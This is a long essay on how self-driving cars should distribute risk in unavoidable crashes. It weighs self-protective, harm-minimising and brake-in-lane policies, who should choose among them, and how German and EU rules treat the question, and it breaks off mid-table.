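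Many non-riders will be in ordinary cars. The philosopher Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that self-protective cars would treat them unfairly. In one of his cases, a human-driven car with two people in it swerves to avoid an animal and stops partly across the path of a self-driving SUV. The SUV has one occupant and three options:

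| SUV's manoeuvre | Risk to its occupant | Risk to others | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Probably a minor injury | The car's passenger almost certainly dies | About 1 |
| Hit a wall | 30% serious injury, 2% death | None | 0.02 |
| Cross to the far shoulder | 10% minor injury | 70% chance that a truck swerves into the stopped car, and then a 90% chance that both people in it die | 1.26 |

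A harm-minimising SUV hits the wall, while a self-protective one crosses the road and will probably escape without a collision. Statistics that count only the vehicles in each collision would then leave out the self-protective SUV's part in the deaths.

The people in the stopped car have no software to protect them. Berkey points out that if the truck were also self-driving, it could calculate that swerving into the car was the most dangerous option for itself. Human drivers can't make such calculations in an instant, so self-protective cars would tend to shift danger onto people in human-driven ones. Berkey expects self-driving cars to be expensive at first, so the danger would shift from richer people to poorer ones. One expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that cars must treat all road users equally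 whatever their financial status, and another warned that lanes reserved for self-driving cars could exclude people who can't afford such cars.

Berkey's worry about wealth applies most clearly to privately owned cars. He accepts that the gap could be smaller if driverless rides quickly became cheap and widely available.

Berkey proposes that makers first reduce deaths and injuries as far as possible. Within that limit, they should spread the remaining risk equally among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. One such reason is that pedestrians impose no risk on others merely by using the road and cyclists impose little, so people in vehicles should perhaps bear more of the risk. He therefore departs from simple harm minimisation and thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants.

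Riders might claim that they deserve extra protection because they make the roads safer by giving up driving. Berkey would accept this claim if everyone could afford to do the same. Nyholm and Smids argue that if self-driving cars prove safer, people who keep driving acquire a duty either to switch or to take extra precautions, such as fitting a device that prevents speeding or stops a drunk driver from starting the car. They answer the objection that this would limit drivers' freedom by saying that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed.

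Their alternative partly addresses Berkey's concern about cost, because most older cars can be fitted with a speed limiter at a reasonable price. A driver who fits one but can't afford a self-driving car has done her part, and giving her less protection than a self-driving car's passenger would be hard to justify. The same reasoning could apply to ethics settings. An owner who chooses a self-protective car when a harm-minimising one is available might owe others extra care, such as driving more slowly near cyclists.

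### What makers owe other road users

Carmakers already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants while making crashes worse for people in smaller cars. If that is acceptable, self-protective software might seem acceptable too. Berkey replies that the SUVs are also morally troubling. He suspects that people overlook this because making a product safer for its users seldom endangers anyone else, and because if one company refused to make SUVs, buyers would just go to another.

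Another objection is that even self-protective cars could make everyone safer than they are now, with their own occupants gaining the most. Berkey agrees that this would be better than no improvement, but he doubts that makers have to choose between the two, because they could explain to buyers that a harm-minimising car is still much safer than driving themselves. That may work, but the surveys on what people would buy don't show that it will.

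Berkey concludes that every carmaker has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favor their occupants. Once one company does, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to follow, since most buyers would choose those cars anyway and a company that refused to sell them would change nothing.

The second part of this conclusion is weaker, since most people in Takaguchi and colleagues' survey preferred to buy a car with a different setting. If many buyers would stay with a harm-minimising brand, each maker that keeps selling harm-minimising cars keeps some self-protective cars off the road, and it still has a duty to do so when a rival switches to self-protective ones.

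Berkey also thinks that minimising total harm would usually spread risk fairly equally, because people can't predict what position they will be in during a crash. But some people, such as a commuter who always drives alone, can predict part of it. A motorcyclist who always wears a helmet also knows that a harm-minimising car would hit her if it had to choose between her and a rider without one.

### When protection attracts danger

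In the helmet case, a harm-minimising car hits the rider with the helmet because she is more likely to survive. Goodall observed in 2014 that the same calculation would direct severe crashes towards cars with better safety ratings, so that "those who paid for safety are targeted". Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes the ethicist Patrick Lin, who gives Volvos as an example of such cars and compares the software to a weapon's targeting algorithm.

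A harm-minimising car would not always choose to hit the sturdier vehicle, though. A strong frame and good airbags make a vehicle a more likely target because they protect the people inside without making a crash worse for others. But weight protects people partly by passing more of the impact to the other vehicle, so hitting a heavier vehicle may not reduce the total harm.

Suppose a 1,500 kg self-driving car must hit either a 3,000 kg SUV or a 1,000 kg small car, at a closing speed of 36 km/h. If it hits the SUV, its own speed changes by 24 km/h and the SUV's by 12. If it hits the small car, its own speed changes by about 14 km/h and the small car's by about 22. A self-driving car that prioritizes its own occupants would therefore hit the small car.

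The choice is closer for a harm-minimising car. If each vehicle carries one person and harm rises with the square of the change in speed, hitting the small car does about 6% less harm than hitting the SUV. If the small car carries two people, hitting the SUV does less harm. A harm-minimising car therefore won't always hit the heavier vehicle, and the owner of a small, cheap car may bear the risk instead.

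Self-driving cars can also shift risk from some people to others in ordinary driving. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a Google patent for a car that adjusts its position within its lane. Between a large truck and a small car, it would move closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have consented to the change. Cars that kept longer gaps behind heavier vehicles could also hit smaller, cheaper ones more often.

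Being known to give way could also put a car's occupant at greater risk, because other cars may move towards it. Suppose a car has to move into one of two lanes. If it moves left, the self-protective car there will hold its course, with a 40% risk that someone dies. If it moves right, the harm-minimising car there will leave the road to make room, at a 20% risk to its occupant. A car programmed to minimise harm will move right because the expected harm is lower, and a self-protective one will do the same if that is safer for its own occupant.

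Owners could notice this long before any serious crash. Geary and colleagues found that people tend to merge ahead of cars they think are less aggressive, and someone whose car lets others cut in every day might well want a more selfish one.

Goodall suggests that designers may need to exclude some information, such as whether a rider wears a helmet. This can increase expected deaths. Suppose a car must hit one of two riders, and the one with a helmet would have a 30% risk of death and the other a 45% risk. A car that ignores the helmet and chooses at random causes 0.375 expected deaths, compared with 0.30 if it always hits the rider with the helmet. Such choices would be rare, so this increase seems acceptable to avoid penalising people who take precautions. Designers could likewise have a car ignore how readily another car gives way when choosing whom to endanger, but still use that information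 to predict what the other car will do.

### Should a car treat selfish cars differently?

Owners of harm-minimising cars might want their cars to give less weight to people in self-protective ones. The best argument for this is in Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, although he doesn't discuss this particular policy.

Kauppinen gives an example in which three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks she should not steer onto the footpath, even to save three people, because the students' recklessness created the danger. But if the three were marathon runners and misleading signs had sent them onto a road open to traffic, he thinks she should steer towards the man, because the runners would not be responsible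 for the danger.

On Kauppinen's account, a person is responsible for a risky situation if:

- she was in a position to know that her action created a significant risk of it
- she could have acted differently at a reasonable cost
- she acted voluntarily

Such a person is "liable" to harm, which means she has lost some of her right not to suffer it. She can be liable without deserving the harm or being to blame. If a risk can't be avoided, others should normally direct it towards her rather than towards someone who isn't liable, ideally in proportion to her responsibility.

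Kauppinen holds that even a careful rider is slightly more liable than someone outside traffic. If a car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or drive into a ravine, he suggests it might choose at random, with a 4 in 5 chance of the ravine. He would not let owners choose a setting that guaranteed their survival at the expense of innocent people.

One objection is that the rider did nothing wrong and was merely unlucky. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that philosophers widely assume driving is a permissible way to expose others to risk. Kauppinen replies that liability doesn't require wrongdoing. The rider chose an activity she knew might endanger others, so it is fairer for her to bear more of the burden. This argument gives sunbathers a claim against all riders, but it doesn't distinguish selfish riders from generous ones.

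The owner of a self-protective car seems to meet Kauppinen's three conditions. She can know that her setting shifts risk onto others, she could have picked a different setting, and nobody forced her. But the conditions concern who created the danger, and a setting often doesn't create any. If a boulder falls in front of two cars, the owner of the self-protective one is no more responsible for the danger than the other owner.

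Her setting matters more when her car passes the danger on to others, for example by swerving away from the boulder into an occupied lane. People in that lane could fairly object if their car then sacrificed them to save her. Kauppinen's principle therefore gives some support to programming a car not to sacrifice its occupants to save someone whose self-protective car has just endangered them. It gives much less support to targeting self-protective cars in crashes they did nothing to cause.

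Any such policy would also require a car to identify the other car's setting. Goodall warned that a maker could hide self-protection in a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. A car with less than a second to act would have much less evidence. Suppose one car in ten is self-protective and a detector classifies 90% of each kind of car correctly. Among 100 cars, it would flag nine of the ten self-protective ones and nine of the 90 others, so half of the flagged cars would not be self-protective.

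Kauppinen doubts that cars will soon be able to distinguish reckless runners from lost ones, since that requires judging what people know and intend. He suggests either accepting some injustice in return for fewer deaths or requiring humans to drive where cars often meet pedestrians. A car can detect that another vehicle has crossed into its lane more easily than it can work out which ethical setting that vehicle's owner chose. Rules based on how a vehicle moves are therefore more practical, and they also fit Kauppinen's concern with who caused the danger.

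### Children and taxi passengers

Even a perfect detector could not identify who chose a car's setting. If half the people in self-protective cars are children, guests or taxi passengers, only about one in four people in the flagged cars would have chosen self-protection.

A young child meets none of Kauppinen's conditions. She doesn't know what the setting does, she can't choose another car, and she may not have chosen to travel. Her parents' responsibility doesn't reduce her right not to be harmed. Treating her as less important because of their choice would be like giving a child worse medical care because her father drove recklessly.

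Harm-minimising cars raise a problem when they carry children. A parent who chooses such a car may be willing to die for strangers, but the child hasn't agreed to, and the parent's willingness can't justify sacrificing her. The policy needs a reason that applies to the child herself, perhaps that she too is safer if all cars follow it.

A taxi passenger is in between. *How does the method change what we measure?* points out that people who take part in traffic accept some risk, and that how much depends on what they do. But accepting the ordinary risk of a ride is different from accepting extra risk from a setting the taxi company chose.

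The customer's consent would mean more if the company told her about the setting and she could take another taxi at a similar price. A notice in the app would not be enough if every company used the same setting, or if her only alternative was a long walk home at night. The company may meet all three of Kauppinen's conditions, but it isn't in the car, so directing the crash towards the taxi would injure the customer.

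### How people divide risk in ordinary driving

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to divide a small risk, whereas most surveys about fatal dilemmas ask people to choose who dies. In December 2021, they showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles, and each person slid the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely. The overall risk of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone in both vehicles involved.

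Each participant saw one of 29 versions of the picture. The cars on either side carried between one and five people. In some versions a cyclist replaced the car on the right. The self-driving car was either empty or carried the participant.

People moved the self-driving car away from the neighbouring car with more passengers. When one neighbouring car held one person, increasing the number in the other from one to five shifted the average position by about nine steps if the self-driving car was empty and about six and a half if the participant was on board. This difference was not statistically significant.

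A participant who cared only about her own survival would have stayed in the middle. By moving away from the fuller car, people accepted a higher chance of dying themselves in return for a lower chance of a crash that killed more people. To check that people had understood this, Krügel and Uhl followed up with 108 of the participants, and 92% correctly said that the risk was lowest in the middle.

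The result gives some hope that riders will share risk, but it has limits. The estimated shift was a quarter smaller when participants were on board. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but they may still have considered their own safety. They were only imagining the ride, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money at stake. The experiment also doesn't show how much extra risk people would accept, because it never gave them exact probabilities. In a working paper on the same experiment, Krügel and Uhl (2022) reported that 4,104 people tried the control questions and only the 1,807 who answered both correctly took part. The sample matched the German population by age, sex and region, but the people excluded may have had different views.

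Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, though the evidence for this was weak. The cyclist's greater vulnerability could not explain the difference, since every collision was fatal to everyone involved. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), a later study of almost 11,000 people in eight countries, did not find this difference again. Participants in all eight countries gave cyclists no more protection than their vulnerability justified. They again weighed the severity of a crash as well as its probability, but the conflict between what they wanted for themselves and for others disappeared.

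People who accept a tiny risk may not accept a 90% chance of death in an unavoidable crash. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices depended on the perceived risk of injury.

Still, someone who chooses an ethics setting in advance also accepts only a tiny risk, so her position is closer to the one in Krügel and Uhl's experiment than to that of someone imagining certain death.

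Ordinary driving may also affect how fairly cars share risk as much as the crash setting does. Suppose a crash setting leads to an occupant's death once in ten million trips. A driving style that adds a one-in-a-billion risk of death each time her car passes another vehicle is just as dangerous if it passes 100 vehicles per trip. Krügel's 2024 dissertation, also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car is seldom both unable to avoid a crash and still able to control its steering. If he is right, most of the risk that cars shift between people will come from everyday driving.

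A maker could sell a car with a harm-minimising crash setting that still pushes risk onto others in normal traffic. In one of Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulations, the egoistic car turned left at a junction before another vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let the other vehicle pass. A regulator would need to examine thousands of turns like that one, as well as the rare crashes, to find out whether a car shares risk fairly.

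## Should owners, makers or the state choose the principle?

Even if a regulator can measure how a car distributes risk, that doesn't settle who should choose the distribution. The prisoner's dilemma is one reason to let the state choose, but only because free choice would leave everyone worse off. Even if free choice did no harm, people would disagree about who has the moral authority to decide. If nobody else decides, makers will, because they write the software.

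### The car as its owner's proxy

Jason Millar argued in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that owners should choose. In his example, you are riding along a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out in front of a tunnel, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar thinks no answer is right for everyone, so an engineer who picks one for all cars picks it arbitrarily. He sees this as an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and hospitals leave those decisions to the patient. A doctor may recommend chemotherapy but may not impose it. Millar thinks an engineer who sets the car's choice is as paternalistic as a doctor who ignores a patient's refusal.

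An elderly owner might always want to give up her life to save a child's, while most people might prefer not to swerve. Millar considers both preferences reasonable. He wants cars to consult their owners only about choices serious enough to warrant it.

In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) argues that a device that settles a moral question acts as a proxy for whoever set it. If Google's engineers program the car to keep going straight, it acts for Google. Millar calls this paternalistic even if the owner would have chosen the same thing.

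Millar's comparison with medicine makes a good case for an owner's right to sacrifice herself but a weak one for any right to sacrifice others. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas an owner who tells her car to keep going risks the child's. No hospital would let a patient save herself by taking an organ from an unwilling stranger. Paternalism means overriding someone for her own good. A law that forbade the owner to give up her life for the child would therefore be paternalistic, but a law that made her car spare the child would not, because it would exist for the child's good.

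### Does choosing make owners answerable?

Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin give a different reason for letting users choose, in a conference abstract printed in *Beyond AI* (Romportl, Ircing and colleagues, 2013). Cars in the foreseeable future will make decisions that would count as moral if a human driver made them, but the cars will not be moral agents, so someone else must bear the responsibility. Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin see advantages in keeping that responsibility as close to the user as possible. They suggest that makers design cars with different ethical profiles, within limits, and that each user pick the one closest to her settled convictions. She would then keep part of the moral responsibility for what the car does.

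An owner is responsible for her choice of principle only as far as she understands it. If she set the ethical knob to 0.7, she would be answerable for counting her own life at more than twice a stranger's, but hardly for failing to foresee how the car would then act in the school-bus tunnel.

The owner's choice also doesn't take responsibility away from anyone else. If the car kills someone because it misjudged the risks, the company that built the risk model is at fault, whatever the owner selected. A maker might want customers to choose precisely so that it can blame them. Taxi passengers and people who borrow a car usually haven't chosen the setting at all. Letting owners choose can make one more person answerable, which is worth something, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a personal ethics setting.

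### Prejudice and premeditation

Nyholm reports that Patrick Lin called letting people choose their settings a "terrible" idea, because some might choose on the basis of racist ideologies. Limiting people to a few fixed options would prevent the crudest choices of this kind. Today's cars also can't reliably detect the personal characteristics that a bigot would want them to act on, as Hölzer points out, though that may change. Lin's objection therefore rules out a completely open choice but not a restricted one.

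Lin also worries about premeditation, since nobody can blame a choice made months earlier on panic. Coca-Vila (2017) agrees in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, an article on criminal law. After an ordinary crash, a court can call the driver's reaction instinctive, or find the act unlawful but excuse the driver. Neither option is available for a programmed response, so it needs a rule that someone can defend in advance.

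Coca-Vila also softens the charge of premeditation by noting that someone who programs a car doesn't know who the victim will be, or whether the crash will ever happen. This differs from an ancient thought experiment in which a shipwrecked sailor knowingly kills his companion for the plank that keeps him afloat. An owner who selects "protect me first" accepts that somebody may die but is not aiming at anybody, whereas an owner who selected a group of people to hit would be planning an attack on them. The charge of premeditation is therefore strongest against the settings that Lin's first objection already excludes.

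### One rule for every car

Makers have the weakest claim to decide. An engineer knows what the brakes and sensors can do, but Millar argues that this knowledge gives her no authority to impose moral decisions on everyone who uses the car. *Quelle éthique pour quelle IA ?* (2024) questions whether companies may build their own view of the good into technology that affects a whole society without a democratic debate first. Coca-Vila wants the matter settled by legislation rather than by companies or individuals.

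One argument for a common rule is that it treats people equally. Suppose two people step into the same street a minute apart. One meets a car that gives her life the same weight as its passenger's, and the other meets a car that puts its passenger first. Their chances of survival differ because the cars' owners chose different settings. Under a mandatory ethics setting, both cars would follow the same rule, although one pedestrian might still fare worse because of where she was standing.

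Other people can also anticipate what cars will do more easily if all cars follow a common rule. Coca-Vila argues that road markings create expectations that carry legal weight, so a rider in the next lane is entitled to assume that a car won't change lanes just to hit them instead of someone else.

A state that imposes a rule also has to justify it with reasons it could give to the family of a person killed in a crash. If the owner chose the principle, telling the family that she set the car that way would be a poor answer.

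Bracanović objects that a mandatory setting takes the decision away from people when their capacity for moral judgement matters most. He cites the German ethics commission, which warned that people would no longer be autonomous in life-or-death situations and that the state would be prescribing a "correct" ethical course. People do disagree about how cars should act in a crash, and any law would impose one side's answer on the other. But states already do this wherever one person's choice endangers another. A driver has to obey the speed limit, for example, even if she sincerely believes that she is safe at twice that speed. If the state leaves the choice to owners, they impose their own morality on pedestrians.

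The objection about who causes the deaths is more serious. Bracanović imagines a committee of experts who can freeze time just before each crash and debate whom to sacrifice, without consulting the people involved. He thinks the committee would be using those people merely as means, and that a state which writes the rule beforehand does the same. A state also knows that people will die when it sets a speed limit of 50 km/h instead of 30, but a speed limit doesn't direct a car towards anyone, whereas a harm-minimising rule can send one into a person who was otherwise safe. A legislature should find such a rule much harder to justify than a speed limit, and a good deal of criminal law is about that problem.

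### What criminal law would allow

Coca-Vila starts from how criminal law, especially in Germany and Spain, treats people who harm others in an emergency. By default, each person bears her own misfortune. She may shift the harm to someone who is responsible for the danger, and she may do more to a deliberate attacker than to someone who was merely careless. She may shift it to an uninvolved person only if what she saves substantially outweighs what that person loses. A freezing hiker may break into a stranger's hut, because everyone owes others a little solidarity, but she may not kill a stranger to save her own life.

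Coca-Vila also rejects adding people together. No single body suffers the combined loss of ten deaths, so each person's claim has to stand by itself. One person who is drowning has a stronger claim than a thousand people who each face a jellyfish sting. He accepts that probability counts, as does the severity of the harm. He then applies these rules to five crashes:

| Crash | What the car should do | Coca-Vila's reason |
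|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail, and the car can save its occupant only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian | Stay off the pavement, though the occupant dies | The pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger |
| Ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and swerving would kill an elderly cyclist | Hit the young adults | They carelessly caused the danger, and their number adds nothing |
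| The car can save its passenger only by entering an emergency braking lane where two children are playing | Enter the lane and kill the children | The lane exists for this purpose, so the danger already falls on whoever is in it |
| Braking for a careless pedestrian would kill a motorcyclist who is following too closely | Choose by lottery | The two share the danger equally |
| A motorcyclist without a helmet will die unless the car changes lanes and slightly injures one with a helmet | Change lanes | A life vastly outweighs a slight injury |

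Coca-Vila thinks a car must not swerve to save a rider without a helmet if swerving would give a rider with a helmet even a broken bone. The car must stay in its lane, though the rider without the helmet will die, because a rider who failed to protect himself can ask less of other people.

In the school-bus tunnel, if nobody caused the danger, a car that followed these rules would brake. The bus is already in danger, and the car could shift that danger to its own occupant only if one child's 10% risk substantially outweighed the occupant's 90% risk at the wall, which it doesn't. The maximin car would also brake. If each child's risk rose to 95%, though, Coca-Vila's car would still brake, because 95% doesn't substantially outweigh 90%. The duty-of-care car would brake too.

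If this approach succeeded, it would answer much of the complaint that the state is imposing a morality, since the state would only be applying rights that people already have against one another. Coca-Vila quotes another lawyer, Nick Belay, who calls self-preservation "ethically neutral and societally accepted" and would have every car put its passengers first. Coca-Vila replies that a passenger's wish to live, however natural, doesn't make a homicide lawful. This seems right, and it is the best legal argument against a setting that favors passengers.

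But criminal law contains several competing moralities, so legislators who turn to it will still have to choose one. Coca-Vila acknowledges that prevailing European doctrine would lead to the opposite result for the children in the braking lane, and that English-speaking criminal lawyers generally base the defence of necessity on choosing the lesser evil, which is close to harm minimisation. His answer about the children is also hard to accept. They are too young to understand what the lane is for, and calling them the people on whom the danger "already falls" restates his conclusion more than it supports it.

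Coca-Vila's lottery deserves more attention than it usually gets. When two people have equal claims, a random choice gives each the same chance, and neither the owner's nor the programmer's prejudice can affect it. He would also give a group of two pedestrians the same odds as one motorcyclist, rather than weighting the draw towards the larger group. This follows from his view that lives should not be added up, and readers who think numbers matter will take it as a reason to doubt that view.

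### Can a vote settle it?

In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviews, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the choice of whom a car saves and whom it kills falls to "we the people", however unwelcome that may be. They think philosophers can help by formulating principles, working out their implications and criticising the arguments, but have no authority to choose.

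Paulo and Kirchmair propose checking public preferences against moral theories rather than simply following the majority. They take this approach from collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method Julian Savulescu and two colleagues developed for contested new technologies, and add human rights as a tie-breaker when the result is unclear.

Age is their example. The Moral Machine's players favoured the young, but 61.1% of participants in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to treat all ages equally when given that option. Moral theories also disagree: Kantians forbid distinctions by personal features, while a utilitarian might favour the young because they have more years ahead of them. When opinion and theory are divided like this, the right to equality applies, so the car should ignore age.

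Hölzer likes the tie-breaker but doubts that it settles as much as it seems to. A right against discrimination may only repeat part of one of the theories. It can also rule out a policy without selecting one, since harm minimisation, maximin and braking in lane are all compatible with ignoring age.

Paulo and Kirchmair's main result has a larger problem. They tell regulators that cars should save the greater number, partly because they think most people want this even when equal treatment is an option. If Hölzer is right that they swapped the two figures behind this claim, most participants preferred equal treatment, and Paulo and Kirchmair's method gives their recommendation much less support.

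Bracanović objects to choosing crash settings by vote because a majority can be wrong. He compares such a vote to referendums on abortion, euthanasia or capital punishment, which don't show whether those practices are right. This is true, but a vote can still give a rule authority. Countries legislate on all three of his examples while their citizens go on disagreeing. Leaving the matter unregulated would also be a decision, and a vote at least gives a say to pedestrians who will never buy a self-driving car, whereas the market gives them none. Children can't vote, which is a reason to protect rights as well as follow the majority.

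If countries decided democratically, they would probably vote for different rules, and a car that crossed a border might have to change its principle there.

### No ethics setting

Bracanović thinks no car should have a rule for choosing one life over another. He presents the question as a trilemma, in which all three options seem flawed, and argues that personal and mandatory settings cause "moral damage" by the standards of both duty-based and utilitarian ethics.

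| Arrangement | Objection from duties | Objection from consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ethics setting | Acts from selfish motives and uses other people merely as means | Favours some people's interests and leads to the most deaths |
| Mandatory ethics setting | Takes the decision from individuals and uses people merely as means | Spreads fear that a car may sacrifice anyone |
| No ethics setting | None comparable | More deaths than a mandatory setting |

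Bracanović concedes the point in the last entry but thinks the extra deaths are worth accepting, just as people accept some deaths when they refuse to torture kidnappers or pay ransoms.

Much of the argument relies on the charge of using people merely as means, which doesn't fit most crashes. Bracanović illustrates the charge with a plane-crash survivor on a desert island who kills another and eats him. The killer uses his victim as food, but when a car swerves away from five people and hits one, the swerve would still have saved the five, and harmed nobody, if that one person hadn't been there. The charge does fit a case from Paulo and Kirchmair that Hölzer describes. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small car with a passenger into its path as a barrier. Two harm-minimising cars that collide head-on to protect the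 four pedestrians on the highway come close to this case. A rule against using people as barriers could forbid such manoeuvres without forbidding every comparison between lives.

The bigger problem is that a car without an ethics setting must still act when a crash is unavoidable. If it always brakes in its lane, anyone who knows this rule can predict who will be hurt. In the school-bus tunnel, braking led to 3.05 expected deaths and hitting the wall led to 0.90, which an engineer could have worked out beforehand. Whoever adopted the policy knew what sort of people it would put at risk, even though nobody compares lives at the moment of the crash.

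Braking in lane also isn't neutral between occupants and everyone else. In the tunnel case it gave the occupant a 5% risk, and no manoeuvre gave a lower one. In the case of the fallen cyclist it gave the occupant no risk and the cyclist a 30% risk. A car that only brakes will often act as a self-protective car would, except that it won't swerve into somebody else to protect its occupant. That exception matters a great deal, but a cyclist could fairly object to the claim that such a car has no ethics.

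Unequal treatment can also come from a car's sensors and training data. Hölzer explains that sensors have more trouble detecting small people, such as children, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A car that brakes for everyone but notices a child later than an adult will hit the child harder, even if it has no rule that compares people.

It is also unclear who would enforce Bracanović's proposal that cars have no ethical settings. Some makers will add settings unless the state forbids it, but a ban would impose one policy on every owner, including those who want their car to spare a child even if they are harmed instead. His complaint that mandatory settings override individual conscience would then apply to his own proposal.

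Hölzer, who works on automated-driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz and writes in a personal capacity, defends braking more persuasively because he defends it as a policy. To justify swerving, a car would have to estimate the extra risk, including how other people will react. If it leaves the road, it meets unknown surfaces and may roll over. Hölzer thinks braking should be the default until cars can estimate these risks well enough. He adds that most such dilemmas would begin with someone breaking the law, so swerving would often shift the danger to people who had obeyed it.

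If cars become good enough at predicting the results of a swerve, this reasoning no longer supports braking. A defender of braking would then need a moral reason, such as Coca-Vila's rule against moving a danger onto uninvolved people. The number of lives at stake depends on how often the choice arises. Bracanović grants, for the sake of argument, that cars without settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and that settings could prevent the remaining 20%. The 20% is far too high, since a setting matters only in the rare crash where the car still has a choice, and it usually saves one person by sacrificing another. Always braking would therefore probably cause few extra deaths, and this supports his case better than the desert island example does.

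### Choice within limits

Nyholm's idea of common limits with room for extra altruism is a middle position. In its simplest version, the law sets a minimum level of consideration for others, and an owner may choose to give up more of her own safety than the law requires, but not less.

Several of the arguments above support this. Millar's comparison with medicine holds when an owner risks her own life, but not when she risks a child's. Coca-Vila rejects self-protective settings but says in a footnote that a passenger's wishes can still count, provided they harm no third party. A setting that can only make the car safer for others would not give the bigot in Lin's example anything he wants.

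How much the cars in such a fleet would differ depends on the legal minimum. Suppose the law requires every car to be at least impartial, and a generous owner sets hers to count a stranger's life as four times her own. If driving on means a 20% risk of killing a pedestrian and swerving means a 50% risk of killing the occupant, the impartial car drives on and the generous owner's car swerves. If the occupant's risk is 90%, both drive on. The two cars act differently only when the occupant's risk is between one and four times the pedestrian's. In the school-bus tunnel case, both hit the wall.

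With braking in lane as the minimum, the cars would differ more often. In the tunnel, an ordinary car would hit the bus, and a volunteer's would hit the wall. If one owner in five volunteered, the average would fall from 3.05 expected deaths to 2.62, and nobody would have died for others without agreeing to. People nearby might not know whether a car would sacrifice its occupant, but they would know that it wouldn't swerve into them to save the occupant. Volunteers would also not be dying to protect people who had set their own self-driving cars to exploit them.

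This position has two weaknesses. It doesn't avoid the argument about imposed morality, because someone still has to set the minimum, and most of the moral disagreement is about where to set it. It also gives little support to the idea that choosing makes owners answerable. Most of the deaths that call for an explanation would happen under the required minimum, which the owner didn't choose, and it would be odd to blame her for declining to be heroic. Nyholm thinks that some choice would make it easier to hold people responsible for bad outcomes, but this is more plausible when owners can choose settings that endanger others, which this position rules out.

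An owner can volunteer only herself, not her passengers. If she has a friend or a child with her, the car would have to fall back to the minimum, and the car might not know who is on board. Asking each adult to give consent on a phone before the trip would solve most of this problem and let taxi passengers take part too. The setting should be off by default, and the law would have to stop employers from pressing staff to switch it on in company cars.

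## What do laws, makers and today's fleets show?

A scheme that lets owners volunteer for extra risk needs a law that sets the minimum consideration every car must give to others. As of late 2026, German and EU rules contain parts of such a minimum. UK and UN rules mainly require careful driving, and US federal rules mainly require companies to report crashes. None of these rules settles what a car should do in every unavoidable crash, so makers still decide much of this and publish little about how.

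### The German rules

The German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016, under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's Federal Constitutional Court. The 20 rules that the commission published in June 2017 put prevention first, so makers should design cars that don't get into dilemmas. For crashes that remain unavoidable, the main rules are:

- A car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
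- It may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission also held that nobody can fully standardise a choice between one life and another in advance, because too much depends on the situation.

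The rule on offsetting seems to forbid counting lives and then to allow it. In explaining the rule, the commission draws on a 2006 case in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. But before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, and software that reduces injuries in general can lower everyone's risk. The commission thought it might also be reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already in immediate danger, but its members did not reach a consensus on this.

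In the school-bus tunnel, the last rule in the list might protect the two people in the passing car, depending on what "taking part" means. They are driving, which creates risk, but they had nothing to do with this particular danger. They count as uninvolved under one of Hübner and White's two definitions but not under the other.

Germany's act on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, turned only some of this into law. It allows driverless cars in approved areas under a human technical supervisor, who can switch a car off remotely. Makers must design the accident-avoidance system to avoid and reduce harm. The act puts human life first and forbids any weighting by personal characteristics, but it doesn't repeat the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people or settle whether five lives count for more than one.

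A harm-minimising car, a maximin car and a car that brakes in its lane could therefore all comply. On the wording alone, a self-protective car could too, since sitting inside the vehicle is hardly a personal characteristic. German constitutional and criminal law might still forbid some of what these cars do, and Coca-Vila argues that it forbids cars from putting passengers first.

Even the act's ban on personal characteristics is open to interpretation. Leben's software uses a person's age and body size to predict how badly a collision would hurt them. A car using this software gives every life the same value, but it may treat a child and an adult differently because the same impact would injure them differently. The act would forbid this if read strictly, but on a looser reading it would forbid only treating one person's death as worse than another's. The Munich planner avoids the problem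 by leaving age and sex out of its harm formula.

### A minimum in EU law, and careful driving elsewhere

| Rules | What they require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 act | Human life first; no weighting by personal characteristics | Numbers, occupants against outsiders, uninvolved people |
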